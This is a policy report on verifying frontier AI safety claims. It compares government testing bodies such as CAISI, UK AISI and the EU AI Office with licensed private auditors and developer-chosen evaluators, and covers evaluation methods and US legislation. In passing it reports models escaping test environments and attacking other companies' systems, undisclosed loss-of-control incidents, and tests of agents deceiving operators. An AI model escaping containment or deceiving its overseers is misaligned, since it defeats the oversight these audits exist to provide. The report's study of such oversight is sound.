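# Who should verify AI safety claims: government testing bodies, licensed private auditors and developers

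## What an AI safety audit is and which bodies carry one out

An AI safety audit is an outsider's structured review of an AI model, or of the company behind it, against a standard. This report covers audits of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a small number of companies train. These developers publish claims about how dangerous their models are and how well their safeguards work, but outsiders can rarely check them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. Few people in the field defend this situation, but the field is divided over who should do the checking: a government testing body with its own technical staff, private auditors whom a government licenses, or evaluators whom the developer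 picks.

### Claims, tests and audits

Nobody has fixed exactly which models count as frontier models. Brundage and colleagues include any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Laws tend to use training compute instead, because a regulator can apply that measure before anyone has tested the model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

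A safety claim is a checkable statement by a developer about a model's dangerous abilities, its safeguards or the company's own practices. One example is "This model does not materially help a novice build a biological or chemical weapon." Whoever checks this claim must still decide how much the novice already knows, how much help is "material", and what the novice would have used otherwise, such as a search engine or last year's model. "Our model is safe" is too vague to qualify, because it does not specify what would count against it.

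To find out, testers run an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. One benchmark relevant to the weapons claim is DualChem, which Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released in October 2026. Scale developed it with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem consists of 600 chemistry questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, which experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could serve a good purpose or a bad one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about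 67%. The models often disagreed with the experts about how serious a question was, and they usually answered questions even when they saw them as potentially dual-use.

These figures do not settle the weapons claim, because a score of 67% measures the model's knowledge of chemistry, while the claim is about what a person could do with the model's help. The relevant quantity is uplift, the help a model gives a user beyond what that user already knows. The direct way to measure uplift is a trial in which one group of novices attempts a harmless stand-in task with the model and another group attempts it without. If, hypothetically, 30 out of 100 people succeeded with the model and 22 out of 100 succeeded without it, the uplift would be 8 percentage points. Such a trial takes much longer than putting 600 questions to a model, which is one reason audits rely so heavily on benchmarks.

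Verification means using a result like that to judge the particular claim. It can also cover facts that no test of a model would reveal, such as whether customers will get the same safeguards that were tested, or whether the company ran a similar test earlier and did not disclose the result.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as work in which independent outsiders, with "deep, secure access to non-public information", check whether what a developer says about safety and security is true. The outsiders also assess the developer's AI systems and the way it works against the standards that apply. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because a model can do harm even if it is never sold, for example if someone steals it or it misbehaves while the developer's own staff are using it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses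 the word more loosely, to cover evaluations, inspections and monitoring, and divides the work into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. Most of what government institutes do is model evaluation, which is an audit in this looser sense but only part of one under Brundage and colleagues' definition.

Audits also differ in how much the auditor has to trust the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They say the two upper levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit of the weapons claim depends on the developer being fairly honest.

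### A pre-release test, step by step

The tester and developer first agree which claim to test, on which version of the model, which risks to cover, and how long the tester has. For the weapons claim, someone must also define "novice". Government bodies bring their own priorities. CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Companies usually give outsiders non-public access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially shape the timing, scope and publication of the work.

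The tester then needs access to the model. Black-box access provides only the model's outputs, much as a customer would see them. Grey-box access adds some of the internals or some information about training, and white-box access provides the full internals. A publicly released model normally refuses to discuss how to make a nerve agent, and a tester who sees only refusals learns something about the safeguards but very little about the model's underlying ability. For this reason, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 notice *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

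A tester with access to a model may still not see everything it can do. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools such as web search, repeated attempts or extra training on the subject. If testers do too little of it, the model can appear safer than it is. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding document for the UK's testing body, calls this problem the "evaluation-capability gap". One successful demonstration proves that a model can do something, but two weeks of failed attempts do not prove that a determined user would still be failing after six months. The weapons claim is that a model does *not* help, so it depends on failed attempts, which are weaker evidence.

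Scoring is the most mechanical part, if the model was not trained on the questions. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test and their scores stop measuring the underlying skill. Scale therefore withheld the DualChem data.

A score means little until somebody compares it with a threshold, the level at which the claim stops being true or at which the developer has promised to act. The threshold defines what "materially" means in the claim. The invented result above supports the developer's claim if the threshold is an uplift of 10 percentage points, but refutes it if the threshold is 5. Developers generally write these thresholds into their own safety policies. Stein and colleagues recommend that they also commit, before the audit, to what they will do at each level of result. Committing beforehand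 matters because a company that has already seen its score has a strong incentive to argue for a threshold just above it.

The tester then reports its findings. A full account of how a model helped with a weapon would itself be dangerous, so Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a complete report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. In the American system, the tester shares its findings with the developer and across government, and NIST describes the outcome as "voluntary product improvements". The public may see nothing. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

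The last step is the decision on release, which in Britain and the United States belongs to the developer. The British institute's founding document states that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. Testing is still needed after release because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and CAISI's agreements accordingly cover assessment after release as well.

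### Who does this work in December 2026

CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. Executive action created it, and in June 2026 a House of Representatives panel advanced a bill to put it into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also relies on voluntary cooperation because it has no legal power to make companies share their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) stresses. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed statutory powers for model access and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British regulation.

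The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

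Outside government, the two best-known evaluators are METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how far models can act on their own, and Apollo Research, which studies "scheming", where a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, although people still often describe it as a non-profit. It has taken money from investors, is building monitoring products, and still evaluates frontier developers' models.

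| Body | Parent | Legal footing | What it may do with a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Executive action; voluntary agreements with developers | Brief other agencies and give developers feedback; it cannot block a release |
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website | Government research body; no power to compel access | Brief ministers and allies, advise developers, publish; it cannot block a release |
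| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU AI Act | Support Commission action, including fines and limits on market access |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency | Government body without regulatory powers | Advise ministries and publish guidance |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Publicly funded research centre | Publish research and testing methods |
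| METR | None; independent non-profit | Agreements with developers | Advise the developer; publish within agreed terms |
| Apollo Research | None; public benefit corporation | Agreements with developers | Advise the developer; publish within agreed terms |

The British entry under "parent" may need revising. UK AISI's website still listed the old department at the end of November 2026, but the government has been reorganising its ministries, and the Commons committee now scrutinises a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

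### How the government institutes began and changed

The two oldest institutes, in the US and Britain, date from November 2023. US Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. Britain launched its own the next day. The British institute had a head start because it made an existing taskforce permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The taskforce had been at work since April, according to the OECD.

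Their first missions differed slightly. The British institute set out to test advanced models itself, and its founding document gave it four areas to examine: dual-use abilities, harms to society (including bias and discrimination), the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. The American plan leaned towards standards. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) tasked the new body with helping to develop standards for safety and testing, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing environments where researchers could evaluate emerging risks.

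Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore soon founded similar institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like UK AISI. In May 2024, as a second summit opened in Seoul, the US announced plans for a global network of these institutes, set out in the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The US institute began its testing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in the same year, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

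In 2025 both governments took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI safety institutes. Britain went first, on 14 February, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, with a new team on criminal misuse and closer ties to the national security agencies. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. This narrowed the 2023 list, although Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change. He had a point about much of the work, since the institute's listed research areas still include alignment (whether models reliably behave as intended), the influence of AI on people's views, and the resilience of society as AI spreads.

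The American change went further. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and complained that "censorship and regulations" had come in "under the guise of national security". The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the centre several tasks that the 2023 announcement had not mentioned: comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors in foreign models, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. It no longer included the authentication of AI-generated content, which had been among the tasks in 2023.

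CAISI kept testing models after Axios reported an expected pivot from safety to acceleration. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had never seen, and had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new directives.

By late October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows from an executive order Donald Trump signed on 29 September, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The centre's list of duties matches the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

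The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to help implement the EU's AI Act. The Office's job was therefore supervision from the start, and model testing is one of the tools it uses for this.

### Four questions for any arrangement

These bodies developed under different governments and for different purposes, but anyone who designs a system for checking safety claims has to answer the same four questions: who tests the model, who pays for the test, who gets access to the model and whether they can insist on it, and who decides whether to release the model after the test.

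Different parties may test a model, pay for the testing, control access and decide on release. In Britain, public employees test models at taxpayers' expense, while the developer grants access and decides on release. A developer that commissions an outside evaluator usually controls access and release, and often the budget. Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors much deeper access than they have today, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Under the EU AI Act, a public authority can demand access to a model and restrict its availability on the market, even if the developer objects.

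## The case for government evaluators

Supporters of government testing want public employees to test the model, public money to cover most of the cost, the law to guarantee access, and a public official to be able to stop a release. Their case concerns the most dangerous abilities, which they think the government should test itself instead of reading about tests that others ran. Few of them want civil servants to check everything a developer claims.

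### Why public employees should do the testing

An evaluator who hopes for a developer's next contract has a reason to go easy on its current model. Stein and colleagues treat this leniency as the typical weakness of auditors chosen by the company they audit. A civil servant earns the same salary whether the model passes or fails, though the government may still care about the result. CAISI's testers have no stake in a particular sale, but their employer, the Commerce Department, is also responsible for defending American technology against foreign rules.

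Private auditors would find the government's classified knowledge harder to match. To test whether a model helps novices build a chemical weapon, someone has to grade its answers, and that person needs to know the steps where most attempts fail. Some of the best information about this is secret. Without it, a grader may be alarmed by a textbook reaction and overlook practical advice that matters much more. Hacking tests raise the same difficulty, because intelligence agencies know of unpublished software flaws. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that CAISI could use such material in a release decision more easily than a private company could.

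OpenAI accepts much of this. Its June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation lists classified intelligence, expertise in weapons and cyber defence, and secure computing facilities among the capabilities "that no private company can replicate". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the blueprint, agrees that these assets are real but says that agencies do not yet have workable arrangements for sharing them with model testers. Khan thinks that building these arrangements may prove harder than gathering the intelligence was. A frontier evaluation also needs access to models, up-to-date methods and people who know how to use them, and Khan says the government would have to acquire all three.

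Testers also learn the developer's secrets. White-box access can include a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Each organisation that receives them is another place a spy or thief could steal them from. Governments already run secure facilities, vet their staff and prosecute people who leak. A developer may also be more willing to show its methods to a civil servant than to an auditing firm that will soon be working for a competitor.

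A legislature can also let government inspectors enter a company's offices, demand documents and test a model without the company's consent. It could give private auditors some of the same rights, but the power to fine a company or keep its product off the market normally stays with a public authority. A government inspector who finds something alarming is therefore closer to the officials who can act on it.

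The last argument is that there are few developers to inspect. Governments usually leave inspection to private firms when there is too much to inspect. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, few enough for one public team to know them all. Khan suggests that at this scale, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessor industry, which would have to start from scratch.

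### Who audits in nine other industries

Stein and colleagues looked for evidence on this question in industries that already have auditors. They chose nine areas of critical infrastructure where innovation is fast and picked one typical product or security system in each. Eight of the cases are American, and the ninth, large online platforms, is European.

They then rated each industry as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on up to seven factors:

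- how uncertain the risks are
- how badly a failure could hurt outsiders
- how much attention the public pays
- how concentrated the market is
- how much it costs to verify a company's claims
- how sensitive the information is
- how specialised the auditors' skills are

The researchers based the ratings on rough proxies, such as salaries for specialised skills and the number of Google News results for public attention. They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. They assumed that frontier AI had six firms, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, compared with 1,500 for nuclear power and 1,030 for air transport.

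| Industry | What the auditors check | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Cybersecurity of plants | 2.66 |
| Aviation | Airworthiness of civil aircraft | 2.43 |
| Life sciences | Medical software | 2.29 |
| Online platforms (EU) | Compliance with the Digital Services Act | 2.00 |
| Defence contracting | Cybersecurity of contractors | 1.86 |
| Electricity | Cybersecurity of the power grid | 1.86 |
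| Finance | Risks of securities products | 1.50 |
| Accounting | Annual reports of public companies | 1.43 |
| Telecommunications | Radio-frequency devices | 1.43 |
| Advanced AI | Models and their developers | 1.7 to 2.86 |

Public bodies do more of the work near the top of this table. In aviation, officials help to develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. In nuclear cybersecurity, they collect evidence alongside the plant's own staff and then judge it. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the firms. So many kinds of device come to market that it would struggle to do more, and a faulty device does relatively little harm.

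The researchers use this pattern to derive a three-step procedure for deciding who should carry out an audit. The first step is to ask how critical the audit is. It is critical if the possible harm is severe, the risks are poorly understood, claims are expensive to verify, or the information is sensitive. For a critical audit, independence matters more than cost, so a public body or a government-appointed auditor should carry it out. The company may choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.

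The second step is to identify who could do the audits most efficiently, based on who has the staff, skills and access or could acquire them soonest. Private firms can do the audits if there are many of them and they involve no sensitive information. The third step is to match a type of auditor to each part of the work, so one organisation might design a test and another judge the results.

Under this procedure, government staff or government-appointed experts should run the AI tests that concern national security, require grey-box or white-box access, or expose sensitive information. Many of these are adversarial tests, in which specialists try to push a model into dangerous behaviour. They take a lot of skilled labour, have no standard method, and can produce a record of how to misuse the model. Stein and colleagues suggest that officials could work in one team with outside experts and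 senior staff from the developer.

Private auditors would do most of the rest. They would check whether a company manages risk properly, carry out most security audits, and run benchmarks through black-box access. Other industries already buy audits of governance and security, these audits rarely reveal anything dangerous, and competition between firms might improve the methods. The government would accredit the auditors and penalise bad work. A private company could keep running a set of chemistry questions like DualChem, while the government would handle any attempt to get a weapon design out of a model without safeguards.

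This division need not be permanent. In several of the industries, including aviation and life sciences, public bodies used what they learned from years of access to companies' information to write standard guidelines, and later left more auditing to private firms. Stein and colleagues doubt that private firms would share such lessons unprompted. As examples of withheld information, they cite oil companies' research on climate change and the financial auditors in the Enron accounting scandal. On this view, the government should run the difficult tests while nobody yet knows how to do them well.

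### Whether the comparison carries over to AI

The bottom row of the table shows a weakness in the comparison. Advanced AI could fall anywhere from 1.7, between finance and the power grid, to 2.86, above nuclear power. The range is this wide because the researchers did not know how dangerous AI was. Their recommendation depends on policymakers accepting that the risks are high, so the procedure cannot persuade someone who thinks the risks are ordinary.

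Events since 2024 support the upper half of the range. Sexton wrote in August 2026 that catastrophic harm from AI was still theoretical but that the abilities that could cause it were real, especially in hacking. Developers have also reported models escaping from test environments and attacking other companies' systems. Incidents like these put outsiders at risk, which is one of the factors that made aviation and nuclear power critical. They are less relevant to other risks, such as biological weapons, where the evidence comes mostly from tests.

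A second weakness is that Stein and colleagues describe who audits but do not measure whether the audits work. They acknowledge this, and say that their figures do not establish cause and effect. This matters because a regulator with formal responsibility for every stage of an audit can still depend on the company for much of the actual checking. The US aviation regulator left much of this work to Boeing's own employees before approving the 737 MAX, which then crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

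AI inspectors would also have far fewer established standards to work from than aircraft inspectors. Stein and colleagues counted 338 published international standards for aviation and only 28 still in development. For AI, they found a European committee still discussing 12 requests for standards. Two years later, Khan reported that there was no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Government evaluators would therefore have to invent many of their tests. They would also have to keep repeating them, because AI models keep changing, whereas an aircraft design stays much the same for years.

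The study's staffing estimate is its least reliable part. The researchers conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. They based this partly on other regulators' staff numbers, scaled to the AI industry's revenue. Scaled this way, the 40 people who audit nuclear cybersecurity would correspond to 1,250 to 2,000 AI auditors, while the 1,200 who handle medical devices would correspond to only 100 to 200. The researchers call their estimates rough, and the wide spread in these results supports that description.

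Other industries have tended to keep tests in public hands when they are dangerous to reveal and hard to standardise. Tests of whether an AI model can help with weapons fit that description well, so the comparison supports keeping them in public hands too. It gives much less support for having government staff run every test.

### The SAFE AI Act

The boldest American proposal for government testing, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, goes well beyond this division of labour. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026): "No industry gets to police itself,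 and AI shouldn't be the exception." Maloy says, more mildly, that companies should show they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use.

Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer). They would test a model before the developer's own staff start using it (internal deployment) and again before customers get it (external deployment). Today's voluntary tests mostly precede a public release. By then, a company may have been using the model for weeks to write code or run experiments, giving it access to company systems.

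Evaluators placed inside the company could also follow a model through its development and notice if an early version had done something worrying, whereas a visiting team sees only the version it receives. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at power plants for similar reasons. The drawback, also familiar from other industries, is that inspectors who spend every day with the same engineers may begin to share their view of what is safe.

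Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. If developers set their own thresholds, even an honest outside tester may only be able to report that a company followed its own rules. The Commerce Secretary could block a model's release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would face civil penalties for violations and be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. States could still pass stricter laws.

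The draft also gives CAISI a task that no testing body has today. CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would need a way to tell when a company had reached the limit, but Khan found that there is no agreed measure of recursive self-improvement.

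Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of three serious bills in Congress. The other two, FRONTIER and MONITOR, leave the testing to independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that the government licenses. SAFE is also the only one with a formal Republican backer, but it has just one and remains far from a majority.

They see the timetable as the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Developers could release several generations of models in that time. The order is also awkward, because the government could halt models long before it had the embedded evaluators who could best say when to do so.

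### Cantwell's principles and the coalition letter

In the Senate, the most detailed support for government testing comes from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the six-point framework she published on 7 October 2026. Under it, NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and update them as risks change. The government and third parties would test models continuously, and independent audits would confirm that companies met the standards. The framework goes considerably further than a bill Cantwell co-sponsored earlier in the year, under which CAISI would develop *voluntary* testing standards.

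Cantwell's framework has better prospects now than when she released it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, taking the Senate by 56 seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so she may chair the committee from January. However, the framework contains no legislative text and leaves penalties for later negotiation.

One of the committee's Democratic aides told Roll Call that tests of whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise. Third parties, the aide said, might be suited to testing whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment. This division is based on expertise, and private groups such as Apollo Research do know a great deal about deception. Stein and colleagues also consider how much access a test needs and how sensitive its results are. A thorough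 test for deception may require examining the model's internals, so by their reasoning it would be a job for public staff or government-appointed experts.

On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Two days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also to override state AI laws.

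The letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asks for binding government-set safety standards, mandatory independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment, and a continued right for states to go further. It also says that companies have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. But it does not ask for government employees to run the evaluations. A system of licensed private auditors could meet all of its demands, so the letter is evidence of broad support for government standards, but not for government testers.

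### Whether an agency can keep up

The obvious objection is that governments are slow. Developers release new models every few months, while the US Food and Drug Administration can take years to reach a decision, and sometimes decades if the rules are too strict. Sexton makes this point despite favouring mandatory vetting. A model that waited two years for approval would be obsolete by the time it was released, and a foreign competitor would have released its own in the meantime.

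Testing itself need not take long. CAISI's evaluations so far have not noticeably slowed the industry. Evaluators inside a company could start even earlier and finish much of their work before the developer wanted to launch. With so few developers, there would also be no long queue. But CAISI's record comes from a voluntary system, in which it never had to defend a refusal in court. An official who blocks a product worth billions of dollars will want stronger evidence, and lawyers will want to examine it.

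Writing rules is slower than running tests. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents. Khan notes that four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents they must report. Binding standards for AI would normally require public consultation and a reasoned justification for each change. Khan sees value in this process, because companies could more easily influence an agency that could rewrite its rules at will. Licensed private auditors would also face the delay, because they would need government standards to audit against. Slow rulemaking is therefore a weaker reason to prefer private testers than it first appears.

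A deadline could stop the tests from dragging on, but somebody must decide what happens when the agency misses it. OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's evaluation mandatory but let the developer release the model if CAISI had not finished in time. CAISI could not block the release even if it did finish. As Khan observes, such a requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI can keep up, and a developer might even benefit from an overworked evaluator. Anthropic proposed a stricter system the same month, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. However, if developers had to wait for the evaluators to finish, staff shortages at the agency would delay their releases.

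Sexton suggests easing this choice by releasing models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. They could use a model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems while the evaluators continued their work, and the developer would not have to withhold it entirely. This would work better for hacking than for biology, where early access does not give defenders a quick way to repair weaknesses.

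### One body with power over release

The other objection is that a single public body would become a single point of failure. It could pass a dangerous model, perhaps because its only testing team did not draw out the model's full abilities. It could also block a safe one, by mistake or because a president wanted to punish the developer. Sexton warns that future administrations could turn such authority into a weapon.

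Private testing does not remove this danger, because someone would still need the power to block a model. Even under the FRONTIER bill, private auditors would report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. Sexton adds that the White House already has something close to a veto. In June 2026 it used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 without a systematic evaluation. A law that tied this power to published standards and test results would at least give developers a basis for an appeal.

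Using more than one tester addresses the risk of a missed danger more directly. Cantwell's framework includes both government and third-party testing, and Stein and colleagues would let the government draw on a pool of approved auditors. The SAFE draft relies more heavily on its embedded evaluators. It separates them from the Secretary who decides, but both would answer to the same administration.

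Sexton also wants release decisions to be time-limited and, wherever possible, reversible. This protects developers better than it protects the public. If the government wrongly blocks a model and reverses the decision a month later, the developer loses a month's sales. If it wrongly approves one, it can order its withdrawal, but it cannot undo an attack or recover weights the developer has already published. The second set of testers is therefore most valuable for models the government is about to approve.

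## The case for private auditors licensed by the government

In the main alternative to government testing, officials set the outcomes that frontier developers must achieve and license private firms to check whether they have. American bills call these firms independent verification organisations (IVOs). A developer would have to hire an IVO and show it confidential information, and the IVO would report to the authorities. The government could still revoke an IVO's licence or stop a dangerous model. Supporters believe that several competing firms would test models better than a single agency could and would be harder for a president to control.

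### From regulatory markets to IVOs

The idea goes back to a 2019 paper by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI. By the time they published a fuller version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Clark had co-founded Anthropic. They thought governments knew too little about AI to write detailed rules, and that any such rules would soon be out of date. They thought companies knew enough but would write rules that suited themselves.

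Hadfield and Clark proposed a market in regulation. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and private regulators work out how to achieve it and apply for licences. Every company in the industry must then buy the services of a licensed regulator, though it can choose which. A regulator has to find quick, cheap tests to attract clients, but unlike in ordinary self-regulation, it also has to make sure that its clients meet the government's target in order to keep its licence.

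In 2025, the California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, a voluntary version of this approach. The state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Fathom, a non-profit that backed the bill, has since promoted the approach nationally under the name IVO. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a similar national scheme the same year. He expected lawsuits to shape AI policy slowly and erratically, so he proposed protecting developers from many of them in return for accepting private oversight.

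This protection gave developers a reason to volunteer, but it also weakened the scheme, because a company that nobody can sue has less reason to care whether its certificate is meaningful. Khan thinks liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption, would give a developer's other duties real consequences. The federal bills avoid this problem by making audits compulsory for the largest developers, so Congress would not have to offer them legal protection as an incentive to take part.

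### Why private firms might do the job better

The argument from competition depends on how the government treats licences. A developer choosing between two IVOs has no obvious reason to prefer the one with the harder tests. But if one IVO finds a better way to draw out a model's hidden abilities, the licensing office can ask the others why they still use the old method. Fathom argues that such a system can keep pace with the science because it holds everyone to one public standard without fixing a testing method in law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball works, also values this flexibility.

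Private firms can also pay more than governments. Few people know how to test a frontier model thoroughly, and many of them work for the developers. An IVO can offer salaries close to the industry's, or bring in a virologist for three months, without changing civil service pay scales. Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditors would spare the public from "relying entirely on governments" for technical skill and speed.

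The political argument is that a president can dismiss the head of an agency or order it to be lenient with a favoured company, but has less control over several private firms. The firms would still need government licences, and a government official would decide whether to stop a model. Private auditors therefore protect the findings from political pressure better than they protect the decision. Protecting the findings has some value, because an official who ignores a critical report has to worry that someone else has read it.

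A harder problem is how the government would know which auditors do good work. Hadfield and Clark's scheme works best when failures are common enough to count. If restaurants inspected by one firm caused three times as many food poisonings as other restaurants, the government could revoke that firm's licence without understanding its methods. AI catastrophes are too rare and too harmful to judge auditors this way, and five years without one might only mean that the auditor was lucky. The licensing office has to judge the tests themselves, so it needs its own experts, though fewer than if it ran every test.

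Brundage and colleagues would give part of this job to a non-profit "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

### What a frontier audit would involve

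*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, is the most detailed account of what these private auditors would do. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system
- theft of models or user data
- social effects, such as addiction to AI

For each of these, auditors would compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would need access to model internals, training details, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They would also see how the company allocates its computing power, which could reveal an undisclosed training run.

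Brundage and colleagues recommend different AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for different developers.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
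| AAL-3 | Take less on trust and examine a wider range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible; research and early pilots |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; pilots after those for AAL-3 |

A company might claim that its model does not materially help a novice build a chemical weapon. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the version the company supplied and report how it performed. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the company's own test results, question the staff who ran the tests, and check that customers will get the same safeguards as the tested version.

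Because models keep changing, auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would expire when those assumptions stopped being true. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions. They would also use automated monitoring of the model and conduct fresh reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

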